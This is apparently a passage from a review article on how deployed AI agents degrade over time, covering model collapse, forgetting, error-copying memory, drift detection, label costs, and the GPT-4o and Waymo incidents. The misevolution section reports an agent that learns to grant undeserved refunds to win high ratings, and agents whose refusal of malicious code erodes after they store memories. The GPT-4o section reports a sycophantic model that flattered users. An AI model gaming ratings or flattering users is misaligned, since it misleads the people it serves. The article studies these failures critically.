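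Researchers call the resulting decline *model collapse*. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it with OPT-125m, a small language model. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced increasingly repetitive or nonsensical text. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance declined only slightly.

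Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers do not normally throw away their old data. They compared replacing the dataset in every generation with adding each new generated dataset to all the earlier ones. In a linear regression problem, let c be the error of a model trained on the original data. After n generations, the two methods give:

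Replacing the data: error = nc

Accumulating the data: error ≤ c(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < 1.65c

The sum stays small because the newest dataset makes up only 1/n of the total in generation n, so its random errors matter less each time. After ten generations, replacement multiplies the error by ten, while accumulation multiplies it by at most 1.55. Experiments with small language models, image models and models of molecules showed the same difference.

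These results agree, since Shumailov and colleagues had also found that some original data helps. The remaining dispute is partly about what counts as collapse. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, showed that even 1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Collapse here means that more data stops helping, not that performance gets worse every generation. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, counted eight definitions of collapse in the literature and argued that the most catastrophic predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions.

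Researchers have not agreed on what share of generated data is safe. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) cites Shumailov's and Gerstgrasser's papers for the modest claim that repeated training on generated data can make a model's output less faithful to the original distribution.

Keeping the original data is also more complicated for an agent than for a model trained on Wikipedia text, because concept drift makes some of the old answers wrong. Engineers would need to keep the varied customer messages but correct the outdated decisions.

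### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Training a neural network on a new task can destroy what it learned earlier, even when every new example is correct. This is called *catastrophic forgetting*. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) taught a small network to add one to single digits and then to add two. It soon got most of the earlier sums wrong.

This happens because both tasks use the same connection weights. Training on new examples changes those weights to reduce the error on the new examples, without protecting the old answers. If the shop retrains its agent only on claims from April to September, the agent may forget how to handle presents returned in January. Mixing older examples into the new data reduces this risk if their answers are still correct.

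*Loss of plasticity* is a decline in the network's ability to learn anything new. To measure it separately from forgetting, researchers have to test the network only on its current task. *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) did this with an image network, giving it a long sequence of tasks that each involved distinguishing two kinds of object, such as two animals. The network kept its internal weights between tasks but received a new output layer for each one.

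A network trained in the usual way reached about 89% accuracy on early tasks but only 77% on the 2,000th, roughly what a linear model could achieve. The later tasks were no harder on average. Over time, more of the network's units became inactive, its weights grew larger, and its units represented less varied information.

Dohare and colleagues proposed *continual backpropagation* as a repair. It follows four steps during ordinary training:

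1. Estimate how much each hidden unit contributes to the network's output.
2. Select a very small fraction of the least useful units, excluding units that are too new to judge.
3. Give each selected unit new random incoming weights.
4. Set its outgoing weights to zero so that the replacement does not immediately change the output.

The new units restore some of the variety that an untrained network starts with. With this method, the network kept learning well over thousands of tasks. The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot while repeatedly changing the friction between its feet and the ground. Standard reinforcement learning eventually broke down, while a version with continual backpropagation and a penalty on large weights kept adapting.

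The repair does not solve forgetting and could conflict with efforts to prevent it. A unit that is useful only for claims about presents may contribute almost nothing between February and November, so the algorithm might replace it just before it becomes useful again. The sequence of image tasks does not test this, because the network never returns to an earlier task.

Behdin and colleagues treat forgetting and plasticity loss as weaknesses of current neural networks, not as properties of a changing environment. A different learning method could in principle avoid both, but it would not by itself correct training data that the agent itself has narrowed or influenced.

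### Memories that copy mistakes

Many language model agents learn without changing their network's weights. They store past cases, and when a new task arrives, they retrieve similar ones and add them to the prompt. If a stored case contains a mistake, the agent can repeat it in later tasks.

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three agents that used GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about medical records, another planned a car's path, and the third identified network attacks. Each agent began with 100 or 180 examples in memory. They compared keeping the memory fixed with adding every completed case, only the cases that a language model judged good, or only the cases that passed a check against the correct answer.

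| What the agent added to its memory | Medical records (% correct) | Driving (% successful) | Network attacks (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every case | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Cases that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Cases that passed a strict check | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The agents did worse when they stored every case than when they stored none, and the difference was clear for two of them. Xiong and colleagues found that an agent's output resembled a stored output more closely when the two tasks were more alike. This helps when the stored output is correct, but otherwise the agent repeats the error in new tasks. To check this explanation, they gave the driving agent the same retrieved cases but replaced its own stored paths with the correct ones. Performance improved immediately, and under the two looser methods of selection, the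 advantage over using its own paths grew as the agent completed more cases.

Deleting cases that had led to poor results raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on medical records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks when a strict check judged the results using known correct answers. A deployed agent will often lack those answers. When the language model judged the results instead, the same deletion method lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, because a poor judge can remove useful examples.

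An agent can also turn past cases into general rules, such as "always refund cracked kettles". Deleting a bad rule may not remove its influence, because the refunds it caused remain in the log and the agent may derive the same rule from them again. Wang and colleagues call this *error reproduction*.

Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps records of past cases but not the rules derived from them. For each new task, the agent retrieves relevant records and uses them directly or writes guidance that it discards after the task. The researchers tested this with three language models on household tasks, online shopping and elementary science. The agents completed ten rounds of 50 training tasks and were tested on separate tasks after each round.

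| What the agent kept between tasks | Average final success (%) |
|---|---|
| Records only, with temporary guidance | 59.9 |
| Records only, used directly | 53.5 |
| Records and rules | 49.3 |
| Rules only | 49.0 |

The title *More Memory, Worse Agents* overstates the paper's result. Every kind of memory in the table had a higher average success rate than the memoryless baseline, which averaged 40.6%. However, adding stored rules to stored records lowered the average success rate.

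A more direct comparison varied only whether the agent discarded or kept the guidance it wrote. Discarding it worked better in all four settings. With Llama-4-Scout, the agent succeeded on 54.7% of household tasks when it discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it kept it. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%.

These comparisons show that permanent rules hurt performance, but they don't show that error reproduction was the reason. Wang and colleagues also traced which stored rules an agent had used when it produced the records behind each new rule. In most settings, new rules were more often associated with failure if an earlier rule in their history was too. The researchers describe this link as an association, and difficult tasks could produce the same pattern by making both old and new rules look bad. Errors can still spread indirectly under their remedy,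 because bad temporary guidance affects the records that the agent keeps.

### Misevolution

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) uses *misevolution* for harmful changes that arise as an agent tries to improve itself. The customer-service agent in one of its experiments closely resembles the refund agent. It handled 100 rounds of simulated conversations and stored its actions together with the customers' ratings. Its behaviour stayed stable until about round 60, when unsafe decisions suddenly became much more common. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

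The researchers tested the same weakness with 40 short histories covering sales, service, medicine and finance. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made unsafe choices in more than 60% of cases when they could see these histories and in none when they could not. Because the researchers wrote the histories to contain misleading patterns, the results show how easily such patterns influence an agent, but not how often they arise in use.

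Memory from harmless work can also affect how an agent handles harmful requests. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B solve ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down useful strategies. When they then asked it to produce malicious code, it refused 99.4% of requests without the stored strategies and 54.4% with them. The comparison with an empty memory cannot rule out that some of the drop came simply from adding pages of coding advice to the prompt.

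Telling the agents to treat their memories as references and decide independently recovered only part of what they had lost. The instruction raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. In the tests with written histories, the same approach reduced unsafe choices from 71.8% to 51.4% on average.

Changes to model parameters had similar effects. Shao and colleagues found that all the models they examined had become less safe after training themselves on self-generated coding problems. When they repeated this training for 200 steps and tested every tenth step, safety declined gradually, whereas the customer-service agent had changed suddenly. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

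Changes to an agent's workflow alone can make it less safe. In another test, an algorithm searched for the sequence of steps that solved programming problems best. The winning workflow generated three answers and selected one. This seemingly harmless selection step tended to favor the most detailed answer, which was sometimes the most dangerous one when the request was malicious. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and adding a safety instruction to the selection step raised it only to 13.1%.

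Shao and colleagues also tested agents that create tools for later use or adopt them from the internet. When agents reused tools they had made, they behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, often because the tool had a security flaw or the agent omitted a check. These tests did not compare an agent before and after a period of learning, so they are better evidence of poor security than of deterioration. When the researchers hid malicious code in public software projects, even the best model refused only 7.3% of the projects. Explicitly telling it to check each project's safety raised its refusal rate to 69.0%.

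## What happens when errors are not reported back

Suppose the refund agent pays for a kettle that was never cracked. Before the shop can correct the agent, somebody has to notice the mistake, the developers have to hear about it, and they have to measure the right thing. Feedback can fail in five ways, and each needs a different fix.

### Five ways feedback fails

The outcome may arrive late. If returned goods take three weeks to reach the warehouse and the agent handles 500 claims a day, it will decide another 10,500 claims before the first inspection shows that an update made it worse. *STUDD* (2021) proposes a drift detector for such conditions and criticizes most detectors for assuming that the right answer is available immediately after each prediction. Early results can also mislead. A complaint about a wrong refusal may come within a day, while evidence of a wrong payment takes weeks,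 so an agent that pays too readily will look good at first.

The shop may see only the outcome of the action the agent took, so it never learns which refused claims were genuine. Suppose the agent pays 800 of 1,000 claims, 24 of them wrongly, and refuses the other 200, 40 of them wrongly. If the warehouse inspected every returned parcel, it would find an error rate of 3% among the paid claims, but the true rate over all claims is 6.4%. If wrong refusals doubled to 80, the warehouse would still find 3%. To detect the increase, the shop would have to pay a few randomly chosen claims that the agent wanted to refuse. At the original error rate, about eight in ten of those refunds would be undeserved.

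Some outcomes are never recorded. A shop may tell customers to keep a broken phone charger because the return postage would cost more than the charger. Nobody inspects it, so waiting longer won't reveal what went wrong. To find out, the shop would have to get some chargers back, for instance by paying the postage on one in fifty.

Errors may also be recorded but never used to correct the agent. Warehouse staff may note in the stock system that a returned kettle was intact. If the developers retrain the agent only on its conversation logs, the refund still counts as correct. This is probably the cheapest failure to repair, because the shop has already paid for the inspection and only has to connect the two databases.

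Finally, the feedback may measure the wrong thing. Suppose the shop counts a case as solved if the customer does not write again within a week. Customers who received an undeserved refund have no reason to write again, and some of those the agent wrongly refused will give up. Both errors then count as successes. This failure is hard to notice because every case has a result. The same weakness can affect the signals that Behdin and colleagues give as examples of usable feedback after deployment, such as completed rides and accepted code suggestions. A programmer may, for instance, accept a suggestion that contains a bug.

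### A booking that changes after the agent has seen it

Within a single run, an agent can act on an outdated value even though the correct one is one click away. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EnvOS* with computer-use agents, which operate software through its pages and forms. They used a simulated office with mail, calendar, clinic and insurance applications.

In the clinic task, the agent had to combine information from the mail, the calendar and a booking portal, then choose and confirm a suitable appointment. The portal first showed where a session would take place. When the agent began to fill in the booking, the software changed the location in its database without notifying the agent. The session page now showed the new location, but the agent had to reopen the page to see it.

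The researchers generated 16 such tasks and ran Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, once on each task under three conditions. The location changed in every run, and the three conditions differed only in the information on the confirmation page.

| What the confirmation page added | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to verify the session, with a link to its page | 2 of 16 |
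| The same reminder and link, plus the current location | 15 of 16 |

With the reminder alone, Opus 5 followed the link in one run. Thirteen tasks succeeded when the page showed the location but failed with the reminder alone, and none showed the reverse pattern. A result this one-sided would occur by chance about once in 4,000 experiments, and the difference remained significant (p = 0.003) after correction for all 12 tests in the paper. The two successes with the reminder are too few to show whether it helped.

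Showing the new location may have helped by exposing a contradiction with the old one, or by saving the agent from having to reopen the session page in a run limited to 48 actions. The experiment does not separate these explanations. It also had no matching tasks in which nothing changed, so it measures the benefit of displaying the current value but not the harm done by the change.

In the insurance task, the agent had to calculate and approve the smaller of the claim minus the deductible (the part the customer pays) and the policy's current limit. The limit changed after the agent had seen it. For example, if the limit drops from 1,000 to 600, the right payment on a claim of 900 with a deductible of 100 falls from 800 to 600. Each model did the same ten tasks twice, once with the current policy shown again before approval and once without.

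| Model | No extra display | Current policy shown again |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Without the extra display, Opus 5 opened the policy again in all ten runs, while Sonnet 5 applied the old limit in nine. Sonnet's improvement was significant in the planned test (p = 0.008), but not after correction for all 12 tests (p = 0.078), which the researchers chose after seeing the insurance results. Gemini's improvement fell just short of significance.

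Opus 5 always re-checked the insurance policy but almost never re-checked the clinic location. Kadu and colleagues point to the instructions, which mentioned the policy in force at approval in the insurance task but had no similar phrase in the clinic task. Opus 5 may therefore have been responding to the wording rather than showing a general habit of checking for changes. The study also ran each task only once per condition, with only 10 or 16 tasks in one artificial office, which is too little data to predict how often agents miss such changes at work.

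A failed run in a test like this need not be the agent's fault. The change might happen before the agent has seen the old value, or the grader might mark a correct booking as wrong. Before any model ran, the researchers therefore checked that:

- the value changed exactly once, after the old value had appeared, and no other record changed;
- the pages showed what the database contained;
- a scripted agent could complete every generated task, while deliberately limited scripts failed where they should;
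- the grader rejected corrupted records and accepted sound ones.

The experiment excluded any task with a check that could not finish. After each run, the software first checked whether the run was valid and only then whether the agent had succeeded. Separately written code agreed with the grader on all 51 clinic runs that counted, including three in which an unrelated session moved. However, that code could not recheck whether each appointment fitted the calendar.

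The grading pipeline still has weaknesses. Another AI agent designed 39 corrupted records to test the pipeline, which caught 25 and accepted 12 as clean. A simple check of the logs caught only four. The pipeline also rejected three of 16 sound records. Kadu and colleagues dispute 19 of the agent's expected verdicts.

These results suggest that putting the current return period on the payment screen would help the refund agent more than adding "remember to check the rules" to its instructions. The agent may still ignore the displayed period, since agents in *AdaExploreBench* sometimes kept following an old rule when they had evidence of a new one.

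### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a great deal of feedback when it released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, in April 2025. Yet the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

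OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. The results of its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Such tests rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to please users could be expected to do well. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

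The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This is a company's early account of its own mistake. It describes no experiment in which OpenAI repeated the training without the ratings, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so the problem was not a shortage of data, and more ratings of the same kind would have reinforced the same preference.

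### Tests on inputs

When the right answers are late or missing, developers can still look for changes in the cases that come in. A typical input test has four steps:

1. Save a reference set of inputs from a period when the agent worked well.
2. Collect a set of recent inputs.
3. Measure how much the two sets differ, for example in the share of claims about phones.
4. Calculate how large a difference chance alone would plausibly produce, and raise an alarm if the actual difference is larger.

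If phones made up 10% of a very large reference set but 15% of the latest 1,000 claims, the test would raise an alarm, because chance alone would rarely move the share by more than two percentage points. The shop can run this test without labels (records of the right answers).

Tests for changes in the input data produce many false alarms. A shop that tests 100 fields every night, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, will get about five alarms a night even when nothing has changed. Real changes can also be harmless, and *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) criticises these tests for ignoring whether a change affects the model's decisions.

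Methods that monitor only the inputs also miss concept drift completely when the input distribution stays the same. For example, suppose the input x is the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1. During training the right answer is y = x, and the model learns to answer x. After deployment the rule becomes y = 1 − x, while the coin stays fair. The model is now wrong every time, but these methods can't detect the change because the distribution of x is the same as before.

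| Input x | Probability before and after | Right answer before | Right answer after | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The change raises the model's error rate from 0% to 100%, but every sequence of n inputs still has probability (1/2)ⁿ. An input test is a rule that raises an alarm for some sequences and not for others, so it is as likely to raise one when every answer is right as when every answer is wrong. This is true of any input test and any sample size.

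Only pairs of x and y reveal the change. Monitoring the model's answers or its confidence does not help, because the model computes both from x. A list of the right answers without the matching inputs would not help either, since half of them are 0 and half are 1 in both periods.

*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), which studies models that rank shares, proves that if only P(y | x) changes, no combination of error scores computed from the inputs can detect the change better than chance. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) simulated pure concept drift in two domains, and none of its label-free indicators changed at all.

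The inputs and the right answers often change together, and *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that label-free detectors depend on this. If generated photographs of cracked kettles differ slightly from real ones, a test on the photographs might detect the fraud before anyone inspects a parcel. An agent, unlike a one-off predictor, also makes later observations. A customer who writes back to protest gives the shop partial evidence about y, so the proof applies to a monitor that uses only the original claims, but not to one that also uses such replies.

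### Monitors of the error rate

If the right answers do arrive, developers can monitor the agent's mistakes directly. Detectors based on error rates form the largest family of drift detectors, according to *Learning under Concept Drift*. One of the best known is the Drift Detection Method, or DDM, which Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed. It works as follows:

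1. After case number i, calculate the share of wrong decisions so far, pᵢ, and its standard deviation, sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i).
2. Whenever pᵢ + sᵢ reaches a new low, store the two values as p_min and s_min.
3. If pᵢ + sᵢ rises to p_min + 2s_min, issue a warning and start saving cases.
4. If it rises to p_min + 3s_min, declare drift and train a new model on the saved cases. If it falls back before that, treat the warning as a false alarm.

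Suppose the refund agent has made errors in 5% of 1,000 checked cases. Then s_min is about 0.7%, so DDM issues a warning when pᵢ + sᵢ reaches 6.4% and declares drift at 7.1%. If the agent's error rate jumps to 8% and the errors arrive evenly, the warning comes after about 330 more cases and the declaration after about 1,030. DDM reacts slowly because it averages the new cases with the 1,000 older ones. After a stable period of 10,000 cases, it would need about 1,740 more to declare the same drift. *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) also notes that DDM can become insensitive over long periods.

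*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) presents ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", which avoids this long average by adjusting how many past results it uses. It keeps a window of recent results, each marked right or wrong. As new results arrive, it splits the window into an older and a newer part at many points and compares the error rates of the two parts. If they differ by more than chance plausibly allows, as they may after a sudden change, it discards the older part. Otherwise the window keeps growing, which makes small differences easier to detect after a stable period.

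Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on how often ADWIN raises false alarms and how often it misses real changes. The guarantee depends on a threshold set for the largest possible variation in the errors, so when the errors vary less, ADWIN needs more cases than necessary before it reacts.

Error monitors can detect drift that input tests miss. In one test by Gama and colleagues, a curve separated two classes of randomly placed points, and the classes then swapped, much as in the coin example. A neural network that kept learning without a detector ended with an error rate of 48.9%. With DDM, which let it discard the old cases, the rate was 1.9%. For a perceptron, a much simpler model, DDM lowered the error rate only from 12.6% to 11.5%.

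They also tested DDM on electricity prices in New South Wales, where nobody knew when the market had changed. A decision tree trained on the recent cases that DDM selected had an error rate of 10.4% on the last day of data, compared with 18.7% for one trained on all earlier data. An extensive search over starting dates for the training data, which used the test answers, also achieved 10.4% at best. In all these experiments, DDM received the right answer after every case, which the refund desk cannot provide.

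The error rate is also an unreliable sign of concept drift. It can rise through covariate shift alone, as it did when phone claims became more common, and it can stay the same when concept drift occurs. In the coin example, a model that always answers 0 is wrong half the time both before and after the rule changes, so its error rate can't be used to detect the change. For reasons like this, *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) judges error-based detectors generally unsuitable for finding out whether an environment has changed. They suit a shop that mainly wants to know whether its agent is making more mistakes, but someone still has to find the cause.

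### The cost of labels

If right answers do not arrive by themselves, the shop can pay staff to check a random sample of cases. The number of checks depends on how small a deterioration it wants to detect. Let p₀ be the known normal error rate and p₁ the higher rate that the shop wants to notice. For a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the standard approximation for the number of labelled cases n is:

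n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

With p₀ = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.08, this gives about 480 labelled cases. If staff audit one run in a hundred, the agent has to complete 48,000 runs to produce that many. The table also covers a smaller and a larger rise, and assumes 500 claims a day.

| Rise in error rate | Labelled cases | Runs, if staff audit 1% | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
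| 5% to 6% | 3,930 | 393,000 | 786 |
| 5% to 8% | 480 | 48,000 | 96 |
| 5% to 10% | 185 | 18,500 | 37 |

Detecting a rise half as large takes roughly four times as many labels. The calculation assumes that the shop already knows its normal error rate. If the shop had to estimate that rate from an earlier sample of the same size, it would need more labelled cases to detect the rise from 5% to 8%, about 1,060 from each period.

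Developers can reduce the number of labels they need by choosing which cases to check. *Time to Retrain?* describes detectors that select only the most informative cases for people to label. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) runs a preliminary test and requests labels only to confirm its alarms. This works only if the preliminary test detects the change. In the coin example, a test that uses only the inputs would request labels no more often after the change than before, so the shop would still need some random audits.

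Staff can also audit a larger share of cases. If they audited 10%, they would still need 480 labels to detect the rise from 5% to 8%, but they would have them after 4,800 runs, or about ten days. The agent would make about 144 extra mistakes before staff detected the rise, compared with 1,440 if they audited 1%. But the shop would have to check 50 cases a day instead of five, even when nothing had gone wrong.

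## Whether the three failures multiply one another

A slow audit does more damage when the agent is making many new mistakes, and the agent makes more of them when its environment changes often and its training covered few of the changes. This suggests that the three sources of failure multiply one another, as they do in a simple model, but that model depends on assumptions that often don't hold in real deployments.

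### An illustrative product

The number of failed runs that one month's changes eventually cause can be written as:

failed runs = changes per month × share of changes outside training coverage × affected runs per week × failure rate on affected runs × weeks until repair

Suppose the refund desk sees two changes a month and the agent's training left it unprepared for 30% of them. Each such change affects 1,000 runs a week, the agent fails in 20% of those, and the developers take four weeks to repair the fault. All these numbers are invented for illustration:

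2 × 0.3 × 1,000 × 0.2 × 4 = 480

Halving either the coverage gap or the repair time reduces the number of failures from 480 to 240, and halving both reduces it to 120. If the two contributed separately to a sum of 480, halving both would still leave 240. Because they multiply, reducing one also reduces the number of failures that can be prevented by reducing the other. Halving the repair time prevents 240 failures when the coverage gap is 30% but only 120 when it is 15%.

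The formula leaves out mistakes that occur even when the environment doesn't change, such as the refund agent's errors on gifts. These mistakes also last until somebody notices them, so narrow data and missing feedback can combine even without drift.

The formula also assumes that changes within the training coverage do no harm, that the failure rate stays constant until a repair fully fixes the problem, and that separate changes don't affect each other. It multiplies averages, which is correct only if the factors are unrelated. Suppose half of the harmful changes cause a 35% failure rate and half cause 5%, while half of the repairs take one week and half take seven. The averages are still 20% and four weeks, but the total depends on which harmful changes are repaired quickly.

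| Failure rate and repair time | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | 480 |
| Developers repair the worst faults in one week and the mild ones in seven | 210 |
| Developers repair the mild faults in one week and the worst ones in seven | 750 |

Both patterns are plausible. If a fault makes an agent wrongly refuse a third of customers, they soon complain, and audits need fewer labels to detect a large rise in errors than a small one. But if the fault makes the agent overpay a third of them, there may be no complaints for weeks.

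Delay can also increase the number of affected runs. If word of an easy refund spreads and false claims grow by 50% a week, 200 failures in the first week become 1,625 over four weeks, compared with 800 if the weekly number stayed the same. Repairing the fault after two weeks would limit the total to 500, less than a third as many.

### How well the evidence supports each link

The link between narrow data and drift has the best experimental support. In the network simulation by McFadden and colleagues, a defender trained only against the first attacker lost 85.1 points when the attacker changed, compared with 39.0 for a defender trained against both. Part of that difference arose because the second defender did worse before the change.

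Wider data helps less against concept drift, because old records do not contain the new answer. After the shop switches to repairing cracked screens, an agent trained on ten years of varied claims will be as wrong about claims for cracked screens as one trained on two years, unless it has learned to read the current refund rules.

The argument that drift and missing feedback multiply each other is strong, but the measurements are incomplete. A fault caused by a change in the environment lasts until somebody learns of it, and monitoring inputs alone may never reveal it. The *EnvOS* experiments support the value of feedback after a change, but they had no unchanged tasks for comparison. Showing that feedback matters more after a change would require testing both changed and unchanged environments, each with and without feedback.

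*Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) describes how a change inside an agent's own software can go unreported. Suppose the shop's system drops the buyer's name when it shortens a long conversation to save space. The summariser, the language model and the order search may all report success while the agent looks up the wrong person.

They propose two measures that need no right answers. *Closure* compares what one part of the system returned with what the next part received. *Contribution* is the share of the uncertainty about the next message that the latest message removes:

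contribution = 1 − H(S′ | S, A) / H(S′ | S)

Here S is the message one side received, A is its reply, S′ is the message it receives next, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If knowing the reply reduces the uncertainty about the next message from 2 bits to 1.5, the contribution is 0.25. When Hafez and colleagues replaced replies in recorded conversations with replies from other turns, the contribution fell by 87% to 92%. However, their records contained no lost messages, and they did not test how reliably either measure would detect one. The paper illustrates the link between drift and missing feedback, but does not show how common or harmful it is.

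The evidence linking narrow data to missing feedback comes mostly from reasoning and mathematical models. Test cases drawn from the same records as the training data share its gaps. An agent also gets no feedback from situations it avoids, as in the policing model by Ensign and colleagues.

This link can also work in reverse. If an agent recognises that a case is unfamiliar and a person is free to take it, the agent can hand it over and get a right answer where its training was thin.

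Other conditions keep failures from building on one another, such as a machine that returns to a stable state by itself or training recordings that spread around the expert's usual path. If the refund agent caught and reversed half of its mistakes before closing a case, the failure rate in the formula would fall from 20% to 10%, and the number of failures from 480 to 240. The thinking models that Sinha and colleagues tested were not misled by wrong answers in their history. Some changes also end before anyone repairs the agent, as when a careless courier loses its contract after two weeks.

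### The accelerating decline in *Agent Drift*

Rath makes a stronger claim, that teams of language model agents decline faster the longer they work. The evidence comes from 847 simulated workflows in office automation, finance and compliance. The Agent Stability Index combines 12 measures, such as how consistently the agents choose their tools and how often they agree with each other, into a score where 1 means perfect stability. For every 50 interactions, the score fell by 0.08 during the first 100 interactions and by 0.19 between interactions 300 and 400. Rath suggests that small errors compound because the agents' outputs return to them as inputs.

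The simulation cannot test that explanation. It imitated the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models, and its own parameters determined which answers counted as correct. Any simulator in which past decline speeds up further decline will produce a steepening curve, whatever real agents do. Rath does not give the equations behind the simulated decline and promised to release the code later, so readers cannot check from the paper whether the acceleration was built into the simulation's assumptions.

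The reported numbers also do not fit together. The two rates imply a loss of 0.16 over the first 100 interactions and 0.38 between interactions 300 and 400, for a total of 0.54. But the four groups of measures that make up the score each reportedly fell by only 45% or 46% over 500 interactions, which would lower a perfect score by at most 0.46. Both sets of figures could be right if the score recovered in between or if the figures cover different sets of workflows, but the paper mentions neither possibility.

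Rath also reports that agents with low scores disagreed more and needed more human intervention than agents with high scores. The 12 measures that make up the score include agreement and human intervention, so some of this difference follows from how the score is calculated. The paper's list of limitations refers to data from financial services and observation windows of up to 18 months, but its methods section describes only simulated workflows and simulated time. The paper offers a hypothesis about deployed agents and some ways to monitor them, but no evidence that they decline at an accelerating rate.

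### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's robotaxi company, described what followed in a filing to its state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer.

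This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals. SFCTA confused stops with cars when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the area. Dividing the stops by the 7,000 or more dark signals the cars crossed would not give a failure rate, because some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

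The environment clearly drifted in two ways. Dark signals went from rare to common while the right response mostly stayed the same, which is covariate shift. Also, a request for help normally brought a prompt answer but now left the car standing in traffic. The cars caused much of this second change by sending so many requests.

The cars may have asked for confirmation because their training included few dark signals, but this is only an inference, as Waymo's explanation of the outage in its filing does not mention training data. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published after the outage, says that the company introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, said in Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have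 failed and called the event an "operational management failure". These accounts suggest that Waymo had too little experience of running its whole service through a large outage, which is a different problem from a gap in the cars' training data.

Feedback did arrive, but late. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. to say that a car was blocking a fire engine. In June 2025, dispatchers had also called the hotline five times without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to send a text.

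The surge of requests did give Waymo a warning of its own, and it suspended service within an hour of the surge. Waymo says in its filing that it has since added alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, which implies that it had no such alert that day. Suspending service did not clear the streets at once. The largest number of incidents reported to the city came between 6 and 8 p.m.

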